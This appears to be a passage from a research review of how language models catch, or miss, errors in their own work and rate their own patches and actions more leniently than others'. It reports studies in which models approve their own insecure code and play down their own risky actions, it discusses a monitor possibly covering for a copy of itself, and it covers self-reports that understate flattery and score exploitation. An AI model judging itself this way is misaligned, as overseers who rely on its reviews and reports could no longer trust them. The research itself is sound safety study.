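Chen and colleagues describe "Wait" as "incidental" because a user message repeating the false claim worked at least as well without it. Their test doesn't contradict Tsui's because they added the word to a claim already in the user's turn, while Tsui used it to restart a model in the middle of its own turn.

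### Planted and natural errors

Tsui's main test is off-policy, because its errors are planted. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) found that chat-trained models respond differently to their own text and to other models' text, even when both are in the assistant turn. They measured entropy, which is low when a model puts most of its probability on a few possible next words. Each of five models had lower entropy when reading its own answers than when reading the other four models' answers to the same prompts. The difference was almost absent in the smallest models they tested and largest in those with around 70 billion parameters.

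A model reading a planted error is therefore likely to be less certain about what comes next than one that has just made the error itself. This could make it more likely to correct the error, so tests with planted errors may understate how firmly models stick to their own mistakes.

Tsui also tested three small models on errors they had made and failed to correct. When the same errors appeared in the user's turn, the models caught 4.3% to 10.8% of them, depending on the model and the set of problems. Each set contained 76 to 274 errors, and the lowest results were barely distinguishable from zero.

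These percentages can't be compared directly with the 64.5% average. Suppose a model misses 100 of its own errors but catches 8 of them when they are presented as the user's. The test includes only errors the model missed in its own turn, so the model's accuracy there is zero, and the formula gives a blind spot of 100% whether it catches 8 or 80. The 8% is more informative because it is the share of missed errors the model would catch if they were presented as the user's.

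Tsui treats the range as a lower bound. Catching an error in the user's turn shows that the model has the necessary knowledge, but a model that misses the error in both turns may have it too. However, some of the catches could be due to chance. In Kumaran and colleagues' experiment, Gemma changed about one hidden answer in eight even after neutral advice.

When the errors these small models had missed were presented as the user's, the models still missed roughly nine in ten. Many of those errors were probably beyond the models' ability, and changing the label would not give them the knowledge they lacked. The share caught might be higher in a stronger model or on easier work. When Tsui left out the two sets of olympiad-level problems, the three models caught 10.5% to 12.5% of the errors in one of the collections.

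### What doubt does to correct work

Self-Correction Bench contains only errors, so measuring false rejections requires a test that also includes correct work.

Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, ran such a test on four open-weight models' own solutions to mathematics problems. The models worked step by step and stated after each step how confident they were that everything so far was correct. Claude Opus 5.5, which could see the reference solution but not the stated confidence, located the first error in each wrong solution. Theron kept only problems that a model sometimes solved and sometimes failed, so that missed errors were less likely to reflect a lack of ability.

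At the first error, the models' average stated confidence was still between 95.1% and 99.9%. Stated confidence fell by 10 points or more at 8.7% of Llama's errors and at no more than 1.6% of the other models' errors. In Llama, such drops also occurred at 4.1% of comparable correct steps. Among steps at the same position in a solution, the AUROC was between 0.500 and 0.561, so stated confidence was almost useless for telling correct steps from errors.

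Theron then edited the confidence figure that followed the first error and had the models continue. When the figure was 10% instead of 95%, they corrected the error 3.7 to 22.5 percentage points more often. With an added instruction to rethink, the highest correction rate was 38.5%, so the models still left most errors uncorrected even when the doubt appeared right after the error.

Inserting doubt after a correct step made the models abandon valid reasoning and lowered the share of problems they solved by up to 22.8 percentage points. Whether the method helps overall therefore depends on how much of the work is wrong. If it corrected 20% of wrong solutions and made 20% of right ones wrong, it would raise accuracy only when more than half of the solutions were wrong. At those rates, a model that is right 80% of the time would lose 16 right answers in every 100 and gain 4.

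These results involve a low confidence figure rather than "Wait", so they don't show how "Wait" would affect correct answers. They do mean that the 89.3% reduction in the blind spot from "Wait" is not enough to recommend adding it to every answer. Theron's results also suggest that the main difficulty is noticing an error, since the models could often repair one once something cast doubt on the step that contained it.

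### Models trained to reason before answering

Reasoning models, which write out and revise their thinking before they answer, had small or negative blind spots in Tsui's tests. The clearest comparison comes from the Qwen3 models, which can run with or without this reasoning. Without it, Qwen3-32B corrected 4.5% of the errors in its own turn, averaged over the three datasets, compared with 89.4% with reasoning. Adding "Wait" raised the rate without reasoning to 79.3%.

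A model with a small blind spot does about equally well whether an error is presented as its own or as the user's, but it may do badly in both cases. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) planted whole passages of bad reasoning in the thinking of models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Some passages attempted the right problem but reached a wrong answer, and others solved an unrelated problem. Both kinds sharply reduced the models' accuracy. Adding "But wait, let me think again" helped considerably with the first kind, but the models still did worse than when they solved the problem from scratch.

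The models had trouble recognizing a wrong solution even when the researchers showed it to them and asked whether it was correct. That is a lack of ability rather than a blind spot. Their response to unrelated passages is closer to a blind spot. They could usually tell that such a passage didn't address the question, but they tended to continue from it when it appeared in their own thinking. Larger models were more easily misled than smaller ones when the passage was short.

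These passages were much longer than the errors in Tsui's simplest dataset, which may be why the models recovered less well. Neither experiment asked the models to rate their work, and they could still rate it leniently even if reasoning removes the blind spot.

### A mathematical theory of the blind spot

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, propose that the act of generating an error suppresses its detection. As a model writes, it maintains an internal state, a long list of numbers that changes with each token (a word or part of a word). An error slightly disturbs this state. Petrova and Vejsiu describe how each step passes the disturbance on with a matrix, *J*, and multiply the matrices for all the steps:

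F = J₁ × J₂ × … × J_T

The spectral radius of *F*, written ρ, is the absolute value of its largest eigenvalue. When *F* is applied repeatedly, disturbances die out if ρ is below 1, and some grow if it is above 1.

According to the theory, a model has a blind spot exactly when ρ is at least 1. In that case, the disturbance from an error the model generated persists and makes text that agrees with the error seem at least as likely as a correction. A user's error instead enters as fixed input, which the model can compare with an undisturbed context.

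In Self-Correction Bench, Tsui inserted the error in both versions, so a mechanism that begins with the model generating the error can't explain the difference between them. Even in ordinary use, a token that a model has generated goes back into its context as input, just as a user's token does. The benchmark's two versions differ in the label on the turn and the place from which the model continues, and the theory represents neither.

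Its account of "Wait" has another problem. Petrova and Vejsiu measure the strength of a word such as "Wait" on a scale from 0 to 1, called κ, and state that it triggers correction when

κ > (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)

Petrova and Vejsiu estimate ρ at 1.31 for one Llama model, which puts the threshold at about −0.13, so every word passes the test. They acknowledge that the threshold rules nothing out when ρ is 1 or more, which is the range where the theory predicts a blind spot. To explain Tsui's result, they use a ρ of 0.95, where the threshold is 0.026 and "Wait" passes with a value of about 0.243. But at 0.95 the theory predicts no blind spot for "Wait" to remove. The proof is also inconsistent, because its calculation requires κ to be *below* the threshold and its conclusion reverses the inequality without a valid reason.

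Petrova and Vejsiu also claim that their theory accounts for the Error Depth Hypothesis from *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), which holds that stronger models make deeper errors than weaker models do, and that deeper errors are harder to correct. But they treat depth as an error's position in the text and predict that errors in the middle are the easiest to correct, which is a different claim.

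The reported measurements don't support the theory. One table gives an average blind spot of 64.5% across four text models, the same figure Tsui reported for 14 models, but another lists the four rates as 64.2%, 61.5%, 9.8% and 7.4%, which average about 36%. Petrova and Vejsiu say their predictions match the measured rates to within 3.2%. However, the theory predicts only whether a blind spot exists, and the 3.2% comes from a line fitted to the results.

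Both models with small blind spots are reasoning models, as Tsui's training-data explanation predicts. Petrova and Vejsiu attribute the small blind spots to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from whether its attempts succeed. But one of the two, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B, learned by imitating written reasoning traces, the method that reduced the blind spot in Tsui's training experiment.

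## Models rating their own code patches and actions

Self-Correction Bench measures whether a model goes on to fix an error. Most review steps instead require a score or a decision to accept or reject. Khullar and colleagues studied self-attribution bias in such judgments, keeping the artifact the same and changing only its place in the conversation. Self-preference is a different bias, in which a model scores its own text above equally good text from others.

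### Three formats and two sources

In the same-turn format, the user asks the model to write a patch and rate it in the same reply. In the previous-turn format, the patch is already in an earlier assistant turn when the user asks for a rating. In the baseline format, the user presents the patch in a new conversation as a proposal, without naming its source.

The researchers varied whether the rater had produced the work itself (on-policy) or another model had (off-policy), independently of the format. If models just rate more gently when asked a follow-up question than when given a fresh request, putting a patch in the assistant turn should raise its rating by the same amount whichever model wrote it. If the rater's authorship matters, the rating should rise more for its own patches.

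Even the on-policy tests were partly staged. For the previous-turn format, the researchers inserted the model's recorded patch into a conversation without the reasoning that led to it. They describe the same-turn format in two ways. In their methods section, they write that the model writes and rates the patch in one reply, but in their list of limitations, they write that the patches came from runs with no request for a rating.

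The paper counts ten models but lists eleven, all released in 2024 or 2025 by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Their main tasks were:

- **Code correctness.** The models wrote patches for real bug reports from SWE-bench, a standard coding benchmark, and rated whether the patches were correct. The researchers chose bugs that a weaker Llama model had failed to fix, so that wrong patches would be common.
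- **Code risk.** The researchers planted comments in the project files that encouraged insecure code, and kept only the patches in which the model had complied. The models rated the security risk or decided whether to approve the patch.
- **Computer use.** In one set of scenarios, an agent handling company email could leak confidential documents. Another set contained 200 prepared situations, half of them involving scam emails, for which the researchers had estimated the risk themselves.

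### How the ratings of working and failing patches changed

The correctness task is the most informative because the software projects' own tests show which patches work. The last column of the table converts each AUROC into the number of pairs a rater would misorder out of 100 random pairs of one working and one failing patch. A tie counts as half a misordered pair.

| Format | Who wrote the patch | AUROC | Misordered pairs per 100 |
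|---|---|---|---|
| New context | the rater | 0.99 | 1 |
| Previous turn | the rater | 0.92 | 8 |
| Same turn | the rater | 0.89 | 11 |
| Previous turn | another model | 0.99 | 1 |
| Same turn | another model | 0.99 | 1 |

Pairing each of 50 working patches with each of 50 failing ones gives 2,500 pairs. The rater would put about 25 of them in the wrong order when rating in a new context, and about 275 when rating in the same turn.

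AUROC fell because ratings rose more for failing patches than for working ones. For example, if failing patches gain three points and working ones gain one, a failing patch that used to get a 5 now scores higher than a working patch that used to get a 6. The scale may explain part of this difference, since a working patch that already gets a 9 has little room to rise. Even then, the rater becomes less useful, because more patches tie at the top of the scale.

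The baseline of 0.99, which means the rater ordered 99 of 100 pairs correctly, is surprisingly high given how poorly Sun and colleagues' judges did on hard cases. Many of the failing patches probably had obvious faults, and the loss could be larger or smaller on patches with subtler ones. In an online discussion of the results, a reader noticed that almost all the other models seemed to rate GPT-5's patches below those of GPT-5-nano, a much smaller model, even in the baseline format, and wondered whether the ratings were informative at all.

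The paper is also unclear about which model did the rating. The main text names Claude Sonnet 4, but according to the caption of the corresponding figure, GPT-5 rated its own code on-policy and Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's code off-policy. The fall from 0.99 to 0.89 holds either way, provided one model produced all the on-policy ratings. The contrast with off-policy ratings is less certain. If the caption is right, the two sets of ratings came from different models, and Claude Sonnet 4 may be less sensitive to the format. However, the researchers also tested many pairings of rater and author, and ratings generally rose most when the two were the same model.

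### Insecure patches and risky actions

In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve an insecure patch when the conversation presented the patch as the model's own. The previous-turn format affected approvals more, while the same-turn format harmed correctness ratings more.

Every patch in the code-risk task was insecure, so every approval was a mistake. But without secure patches for comparison, the task can't show whether the model became worse at recognizing insecure code or just approved more patches of every kind. Leniency alone is still harmful to anyone who relies on the model's review to block bad code.

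Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new context, but 0 when the leak was its own earlier action. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times less common, so random variation is an unlikely explanation. The researchers excluded cases in which a model refused to accept that it had taken the harmful action. The model may have judged the action most severely in those cases, so excluding them could overstate the average bias.

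AI safety researchers worry that a model monitoring another copy of itself might deliberately cover for it. Khullar and colleagues point out that self-attribution bias can have a similar result without any intent to collude, so ruling out collusion isn't enough to show that a monitor is reliable.

Models can show the bias even when they didn't really author the action. An earlier version of the research, *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, reports that models forced to click a phishing link rated the click as 20% less risky than when they judged it in isolation. Models also showed a bias in the 200 prepared computer-use situations, although they had generated none of the actions they rated.

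Results were weaker for multiple-choice questions and essays. In the multiple-choice task, models rated every option, chose one, and rated them all again. The researchers also presented other options as the model's choice to check for anchoring, which would raise the rating of any option presented that way. Models tended to favor the option they had actually chosen, but not consistently.

The paper's results for essays are contradictory. According to the main text, models more often rated an essay as less harmful when it was presented as their own. But a table in the appendix, as labeled, shows seven of ten models becoming more critical. The two would agree if the table is mislabeled and actually gives raw changes in harmfulness ratings, where a minus sign means a milder rating.

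### Why tests on other models' work miss the bias

Developers often test a reviewer on a fixed set of patches that it did not write. In the correctness task, such a test would have given an AUROC of 0.99 for all three formats, so the developer would have had no reason to avoid asking for the review as a follow-up question in the same conversation. That format takes the least compute because the system can reuse its processing of the text so far.

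The developer might also set the wrong threshold. Suppose a model rates 100 defective patches written by another model. Five score 7 or higher, 15 score 5 or 6, and the other 80 score lower. The developer requires a 7 for approval and expects to catch 95% of defective patches. In use, the model rates its own patches in the conversation where it wrote them, and its ratings of defective ones rise by two points. Defective patches that would have scored 5 or 6 now pass too, so the developer catches only 80%.

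Raising the threshold to 9 would bring the figure back to 95%. But it would also reject working patches whose ratings had risen by less than two points, and the developer would first have to find the problem by testing the model on its own patches.

Models may respond differently to their own work because they can recognize it to some extent. Asvin G. and Lindsey traced this ability through the training of OLMo 3, an open model with released versions from several stages. Before chat training, the model was about equally certain of the next word when reading its own text and other models' text. After training on example conversations, it was more certain when reading its own text, but only in the assistant turn. After later stages, this was also true in the user turn. Real authorship and placement in the assistant turn, the two conditions that produced the strongest self-attribution bias,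 therefore also matter for this kind of recognition. The connection between recognition and the bias remains a guess, because Asvin G. and Lindsey did not measure how models rate quality.

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, asked models whether earlier assistant turns were their own. Claude Opus 4.5 recognized 9% to 35% of inserted turns that contradicted its usual preferences as not its own, depending on how the researchers inserted them, and never disowned a turn it had written in that test. Models rarely questioned who had written a turn unless asked. They also relied on clues that had little to do with authorship, such as stray formatting left by the testing software. Some claimed successful coding runs as their own more readily than failed ones. If models that rate patches do the same, another model's defective patches could seem foreign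 to them partly because the patches are defective.

Readers of the research also asked whether models are easier on themselves than on others when the format stays the same. A direct comparison is difficult because some models write better patches and some raters are stricter. One reader proposed a way to cancel out both differences, using two models, A and B, that rate how suspicious each other's actions and their own are:

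leniency toward own work = average of (A rates B, B rates A) − average of (A rates A, B rates B)

If A gives B's actions a 6 and its own a 4, while B gives both a 3, the average rating for the other model's actions is 4.5 and the average self-rating is 3.5, a difference of 1 point. Each model appears once as rater and once as author in both averages, so A's strictness and the quality of B's actions cancel out. Khullar and colleagues instead measured the change from each rater's baseline. In the correctness task, they found that baseline ratings were about the same for the model's own work (on-policy) and other models' work (off-policy). The model rated its own work higher than the others' only when that work appeared in the assistant turn.

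### When the prompt says who wrote the work

In the baseline format, Khullar and colleagues also told the rater either that it had written the patch, that another model had, or nothing about the author. Each model's average ratings of the same insecure patches usually stayed within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale. Telling the rater who wrote the patch affected its ratings much less than placing the patch in the rater's own turn.

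In two tests, newer models mostly showed little or no preference for work labeled as their own company's. In *The Quiet Bundling*, coding agents running Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 graded 25 pieces of Python code, randomly labeled as the work of Claude, Codex (OpenAI's coding agent), a human or no specific author. Neither agent scored code meaningfully higher when it carried its own company's label, and both slightly preferred code labeled as human. In a test described in Anthropic's safety report for Claude Mythos Preview, models read transcripts attributed to either Claude or another company's model and scored how safely the agent had behaved. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 favored the Claude label by less than 0.2 points out of ten, while Claude Haiku 4.5 showed a clearer preference for it.

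Other experiments found that labels matter more. In Chae and colleagues' test with story elements, the "own" label raised scores by 0.43 points on average. Six of the ten judges gave higher scores to selections labeled as their own than they had given to unlabeled selections, and lower scores to those labeled as another model's. When the researchers repeated the test with research proposals, the "own" label raised ratings for novelty and overall quality but lowered those for feasibility.

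In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) asked models multiple-choice questions. After a correct answer, they showed the model an argument for a wrong option and asked again. When the argument had no stated author, models changed their answers in 48.7% of cases, averaged over seven models. When told that they had written the argument themselves in an earlier session, they changed their answers in 55.7% of cases. The increase ranged from 0.5 percentage points for the smallest Llama model, which changed nearly every answer even without being told this, to 18.7 points for a small Qwen model.

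| Experiment | What the model judged | Labels compared | Effect of the "own" label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khullar and colleagues | insecure patches | own, another model's, none | usually within 0.5 points of 10 |
| *The Quiet Bundling* | Python code | own company's, rival's, human, none | no meaningful bonus |
| Anthropic | agents' behavior | Claude's, another company's model's | under 0.2 points of 10 for Opus 4.5 and 4.6 |
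| Chae and colleagues | story elements | own, another model's | 0.43 points higher on a 1–7 scale |
| Chae and colleagues | research proposals | own, another model's | 0.20 points higher overall on a 1–10 scale |
| Nikeghbal and colleagues | arguments for wrong answers | own, none | 7.1 percentage points more answers changed |

These results conflict less than they seem to. The effect on research proposals falls within the half-point range that Khullar and colleagues found for patches. The effect on story elements is somewhat larger, at about 0.7 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Changes of answer are a different kind of measure, because a model that is almost undecided will switch after a very small influence.

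The type of judgment probably matters too. An insecure patch contains a fault that the rater can find in the code, whoever wrote it, while a set of story elements has no right answer, which leaves the judge with less evidence besides the label. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports a similar effect where models had no finished work to inspect. Models predicted lower rates of harmful behavior when asked about themselves than when asked about a generic AI agent, although the researchers added this analysis after seeing their results.

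Nikeghbal and colleagues' questions had right answers, so the lack of one can't explain their result. But they labeled an argument as the model's own, and a model could reasonably give more weight to an argument from a source it considers reliable. They compared this label only with no label, so crediting the argument to another capable model might have changed as many answers.

Labels that name a company or model may also fail to produce favoritism because the rater doesn't connect the name with itself. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that models' preference for themselves disappeared when they were accessed through APIs, where they often couldn't tell which model they were. Telling a model its identity brought the preference back, and telling it that it was a different model made it favor that one. In Anthropic's test, Haiku 4.5 also showed more favoritism when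 its instructions reminded it that it was Claude. Confusion about identity can't explain the weak effect of "your patch", because that label doesn't depend on the model's name.

Telling a model who wrote the work seems to have a small effect on its rating, which grows when the work gives it little to check. The large effect on code appears when the model actually wrote the patch and sees it in its own turn of the conversation. Crediting the patch to another model may still weaken that effect, since Gemma's bias toward its visible answer vanished when Kumaran and colleagues credited the answer to another model.

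### Whether more reasoning helps

Khullar and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 different amounts of hidden reasoning before it rated the risk of its patches, and found that more reasoning did not consistently reduce the bias. But the reasoning models Tsui tested had almost no blind spot for errors in their own turn.

The two tasks use reasoning differently. A model that has "1 + 1 = 3" in its turn can redo the sum and give the right answer without judging the earlier one. To rate a security flaw a 4 or an 8, the model has to decide how serious the flaw is, which it can't settle by calculation, and a longer deliberation can start from the same lenient view. Tsui also measured a different outcome, the number of correct final answers. A model could repair a faulty patch and still rate the original too highly.

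Tsui's clearest result came from turning reasoning on or off, whereas Khullar and colleagues varied how much reasoning one model could do. A short stretch of reasoning might provide most of the benefit, so adding more would help little. Tsui also planted the errors, while Khullar and colleagues had the model rate its own patches, which it may be less likely to mark as wrong.

Reasoning can itself mislead a rater who can still see it. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026), models judged their own answers immediately after giving them. They accepted answers at about the same rate when they acted as outside judges who could see the reasoning, but at a quite different rate when they could not see it. The visible reasoning therefore seems to have misled the judges whether or not they had written it.

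Seeing its earlier reasoning can't be what biased the model's patch ratings, because Khullar and colleagues removed that reasoning before asking for a rating. The bias was weaker in some cases after longer reasoning. They suggest that removing long reasoning makes the patch look less like something the model would have written at that point, so the test becomes more off-policy.

The best explanation for the disagreement is that reasoning helps a model much more when it can redo the work and check the result than when it only has to give a score. Researchers could test this by having the same models rate and repair the same faulty patches, with and without reasoning.

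### Longer sessions and newer models

Khullar and colleagues used simple prompts and short conversations. A coding agent might work for hours before it rates a patch, and its software may have replaced much of the conversation with a summary by then. The bias could grow with the amount of work before the patch, or shrink if the summary removes the text the model would recognize. A reader in the online discussion asked how much of the effect comes from having the patch already in the context and how much comes from the process that produced it. It would help to separate the two if researchers kept the patch in the model's turn but removed or replaced the steps before it.

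The researchers also had few examples of models taking seriously harmful actions without being steered into them, so the size of the bias in such cases is uncertain.

Tests on newer models cover only parts of the experiment. Anthropic's test included later Claude models, but a different, smaller model wrote all the transcripts. The small effects the test found are therefore effects of the label, and they can't show whether those models are lenient toward their own work.

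In *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), four recent reasoning models reported their own misbehavior, such as flattering a user or exploiting a flaw in how a task was scored, and rated how serious it was. An outside judge rated 478 of the reported cases as medium or high severity. The models rated 474 of those as low, although they usually identified the type of misbehavior correctly.

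The outside judge could have been too harsh. The models also did not rate the same behavior in a new conversation, so they might understate anyone's misbehavior as much as their own. Either way, a developer couldn't fix these ratings by moving a threshold, because nearly all cases, serious and minor, received the same rating.

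## Reviews in the same session, in a fresh session and repeated

Khullar and colleagues asked models for ratings, but someone who opens a new session for a review usually wants a list of faults. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) compared the lists that Claude Opus 4.6 produced with and without the drafting conversation. Song later revised the paper and weakened its main conclusion.

Claude wrote 30 artifacts in Korean: ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. In separate sessions, it then planted five errors in each, 150 in all: a factual error, a contradiction, a problem that would appear in real use, a passage that readers could misunderstand and an omission. A function for counting business days, for example, treated Saturday as a working day.

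Claude then reviewed each artifact under four conditions, with three runs of each, for a total of 360 reviews. The table gives the corrected scores, including the precision and recall Song published in a later study using the same data.

| Review | What the reviewer sees | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | artifact only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Same session, first review | drafting conversation | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
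| Fresh session with request | original request and artifact | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | drafting conversation and first review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

The fresh-session review had a statistically significant advantage only over the second same-session review. Compared with a single same-session review, it found slightly fewer of the planted errors but reported fewer problems that didn't match any planted error.

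Reviewing in a fresh session didn't clearly turn up different errors either. Song measured the overlap between two reviews as the findings they shared divided by all the findings in either. It averaged 59.9% between a fresh-session and a same-session review, 52.2% between two fresh-session reviews and 61.8% between two same-session reviews. If the drafting conversation had kept the reviewer from seeing particular errors, the mixed pairs should have overlapped less than the other pairs.

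### Why the revised conclusion is weaker

In the first version, Song reported an F1 of 24.6% for the single same-session review and said the fresh session was significantly better than all three alternatives. Song concluded that "the benefit comes from context separation itself". The old figures still circulate, including in Song's follow-up on repeated review.

The scores for each run show what went wrong.

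| Review | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | 37.2% | 25.0% | 23.7% | 28.6% |
| Same session, first review | 25.7% | 28.6% | 19.4% (excluded) | 27.1% |
| Fresh session with request | 23.8% | 20.8% | 26.9% | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | 18.7% | 22.5% | 23.9% | 21.7% |

Song tested for significance only on the first run, the only one in which the fresh session did best. The fresh session found 56 of the planted errors in that run, but 37 and 29 in the other two. Its best and worst runs were 13.5 points apart, while its average differed from that of the single same-session review by 1.5 points.

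While auditing the records, Song also found that 92% of the fault descriptions in the third same-session run appeared word for word in the script that had created the result files. They may have been genuine model output that someone pasted into the script, but Song could not confirm this and excluded the run. Because it had the lowest score of the three, excluding it raised the same-session average from 24.6% to 27.1% and reduced the fresh session's lead from 4.0 points to 1.5.

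If the two kinds of review were equally good, a difference this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time with the doubtful run included and 26% of the time without it. Even the 2% result would not have been significant under the correction Song applied for the nine comparisons in the later study. The original claim therefore depended on using one favorable run as well as on including the doubtful one.

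The exclusion doesn't make the remaining scores reliable. Song kept no raw model output for any of the four conditions. Another session had transcribed the reviews into structured files, and in several runs all 30 files have the same timestamp. Song describes the remaining records as unverified.

Song now concludes that anyone who wants a second review should get it in a fresh session. But in this experiment, only the second same-session review focused on what an earlier review had missed, so it is fairer to compare the combined findings of two reviews of each kind. In the first run, the two same-session reviews together found 53 of the 150 errors, and two fresh-session reviews found 64. Other pairs of fresh-session runs found as few as 45, so the advantage of fresh sessions is uncertain.

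### What the same-session reviewer saw

Song's same-session reviews may not have reproduced an ordinary same-session review. According to Song, all the reviews ran through Claude Code's agent tool, which starts a new session with nothing carried over. The reviewer was therefore not the session that had written the artifact, and would have had to receive the drafting conversation as text. The experiment's script puts the review request after that conversation, but Song did not record the prompts these reviewers received.

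How the conversation reached the reviewer could make a large difference. If someone pasted it into a user message, the artifact was in the user's turn, where Tsui found that models correct errors more readily. The condition would then have lacked the feature most likely to cause a bias, which is having the artifact in the model's own turn. Claude also planted the errors after writing the artifacts, so the original conversation would have contained the correct text, and a reviewer who could see both versions could find the errors by comparing them.

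The planted errors weren't Claude's own mistakes either. Claude changed a correct function into a wrong one, so it knew that Saturday isn't a business day. The experiment therefore can't show whether a model defends its own mistakes. It may also overstate how many of its own mistakes a model would find in a new session, because a new session doesn't remove the model's blind spots.

The best-scoring fresh session lacked both the drafting conversation and the original request, so the closest match for the single same-session review is the fresh session that had the request. The same-session review scored higher, at 27.1% to 23.8%. But Song did not test that difference, and the task wording differed, so the result doesn't establish that the drafting conversation helps.

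Language also complicates the comparison. In the first run, 20 of the 30 fresh-session reviews were in English, while the same-session reviews were mostly in Korean. Claude may reason better in English, which would favor the fresh-session reviews, but the scoring program looked for keywords from Korean descriptions of the errors and could have missed correct findings in English. Nobody has measured the size of either effect.

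### Reviewing again in another fresh session

In *More Rounds, More Noise*, Song (2026) used the same 30 artifacts to test whether a second round of review helps when both rounds take place in fresh sessions. The first reviewer saw only the artifact. In two of the conditions, it then wrote follow-up questions, and the second reviewer saw either the questions alone or the questions with answers. Another session, which had seen only the artifact and the questions, answered in the role of the author. In the last condition, the second reviewer also saw only the artifact.

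The table gives averages per artifact and combines the findings from both rounds. Repeats are further findings about a planted error that the reviewers had already reported.

| Reviews | Planted errors found (of 5) | False positives | Repeats | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 2.64 | 5.23 | 1.43 | 29.7% | 52.9% | 37.6% |
| Two, second sees questions | 2.96 | 9.17 | 3.27 | 19.7% | 59.1% | 29.3% |
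| Two, second sees questions and answers | 3.03 | 8.47 | 3.70 | 20.4% | 60.7% | 30.3% |
| Two, second sees artifact only | 3.10 | 9.70 | 5.60 | 16.8% | 62.0% | 26.3% |

With questions and answers, the second round raised recall by about 8 percentage points but produced 62% more false positives. It added 0.37 real errors and 3.24 false positives per artifact, or roughly nine false positives for every real error. In half the artifacts, it found no new real errors. In a pilot with ten artifacts, F1 fell further after a third round, from 27.0% to 21.6%.

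Song attributes this to pressure to report something after the first round has found all the real errors. However, the first round found little more than half of them, so two or more usually remained. Those may have been too hard for Claude to find, which would leave it in much the same position as if there were none. Some of the false positives could also be real defects that nobody planted. Song checked 20 borderline cases by hand and judged them all to be false positives, but that is a small sample of the total.

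Pooling the findings keeps everything the first reviewer found, so recall can't fall, but every new false positive lowers precision, which is why F1 is lower. Whether the second round is worth having depends on how much work it takes to check a finding. Reading nine false alarms to find one more error may be worthwhile for code that handles payments but a waste of time for a tutorial on Docker.

### Whether later reviewers need more information

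Song found that reviewers in the second round did better with more information. F1 was 30.3% with questions and answers, 29.3% with questions alone and 26.3% with neither. Adding answers to the questions made no significant difference, so the answers added little or nothing. Having both was significantly better than having neither, though Song ran the condition with neither only once and the others three times.

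The second reviewer who saw only the artifact found the most new errors, 0.43 per artifact compared with 0.37 and 0.34, so this advantage didn't come from finding more errors. That reviewer scored worst because it also raised more false alarms and repeated more of the first reviewer's findings. Song counted those repeats against precision, though a team would normally merge them. Without that penalty, one review still scores best, with an F1 of about 41% calculated from the averages in the table, compared with 37% for two reviews with questions and answers and 35% for each of the other two conditions. The second reviewer who saw only the artifact then does as well as the one who saw the questions.

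Extra information can also distract a reviewer. In the pilot, Song asked the second reviewer to check whether the author's answers were right. In one case, three of the reviewer's four new findings were about the answers instead of the artifact. After Song told reviewers to treat the answers as background, false positives fell only from 11.4 to 10.5 per artifact.

Song got the best score by using additional reviews to filter findings. Three separate fresh-session reviews, keeping only findings that appeared in at least two, had an F1 of 39.3%. That is well above any of the two-round results, but only 1.7 points above a single review, which needed a third as many calls.

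The follow-up also shows how much these scores depend on the program that matches findings to errors. Its single fresh-session review had an F1 of 37.6%, compared with 28.6% in the original experiment. Song attributes the increase to a new program that handles Korean word endings better, and reports that the original fresh-session reviews score about as high when rescored with it. If the new program raises the scores of Korean and English reviews by different amounts, it could also change the original ranking.

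### A checker that shares the maker's memory

An independent test supports separate contexts more clearly, although it measured the finished work and not the reviews. In *VETR*, Ma, Ai and colleagues (2026) built a system that edits three-dimensional scenes by changing their code until the resulting image resembles a target. One model instance, the generator, writes the changes. Another, the verifier, compares the new image with the target and describes what is still wrong. By default, the verifier starts each comparison without the generator's history.

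The researchers ran 280 tasks with GPT-5.6-luna, once with separate memories for the generator and verifier and once with a shared memory. Sharing memory raised one measure of error in the final image by 12.7% and another by 23.7%, both statistically significant increases. On the first measure, the version with separate memories did better on 164 tasks and worse on 113.

Removing the verifier raised the same two error measures by 6.6% and 28.2%, so a verifier that shared the generator's memory was about as useful as no verifier. But when Ma and colleagues let the generator see only its last three messages instead of 24, the errors rose by 48.5% and 79.0%. The history that helps a model continue its work may make it worse at checking the result.

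This comparison avoids one weakness of Song's, because the verifier had access to the target image in both versions. However, sharing one memory can change the generator's input as well as the verifier's, so worse edits could explain part of the loss. The shared memory was also longer, and a model may do worse with more text in its context even if it wrote none of it.

### Long contexts as a rival explanation

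Song estimates that a drafting session often exceeds 50,000 tokens, while a fresh review of the result needs about 5,000. If length alone makes models less accurate, a fresh session could help even a model with no bias toward its own work.

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of length by inserting irrelevant text between the facts of a problem and the question. With 30,000 tokens of essays in between, Llama-3.1-8B could repeat the problem word for word in 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice questions, but its accuracy on them was 24.2% lower than without the essays. The model had become worse at using facts it could still repeat.

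The essays might have distracted the model, so the researchers replaced them with blank space, and then prevented the model from processing the filler. In the second case, only the distance between the facts and the question changed. Llama's accuracy still fell from 97% to 47% at adding three numbers from a list, and from about 86% to 67% on grade-school word problems.

Larger commercial models were mostly less affected. With blank space as filler, GPT-4o lost at most 8.5 percentage points on any task, and Gemini 2.0 did better on word problems than without it. All the models in the study date from early 2025 or earlier, so the effect may be smaller in current ones.

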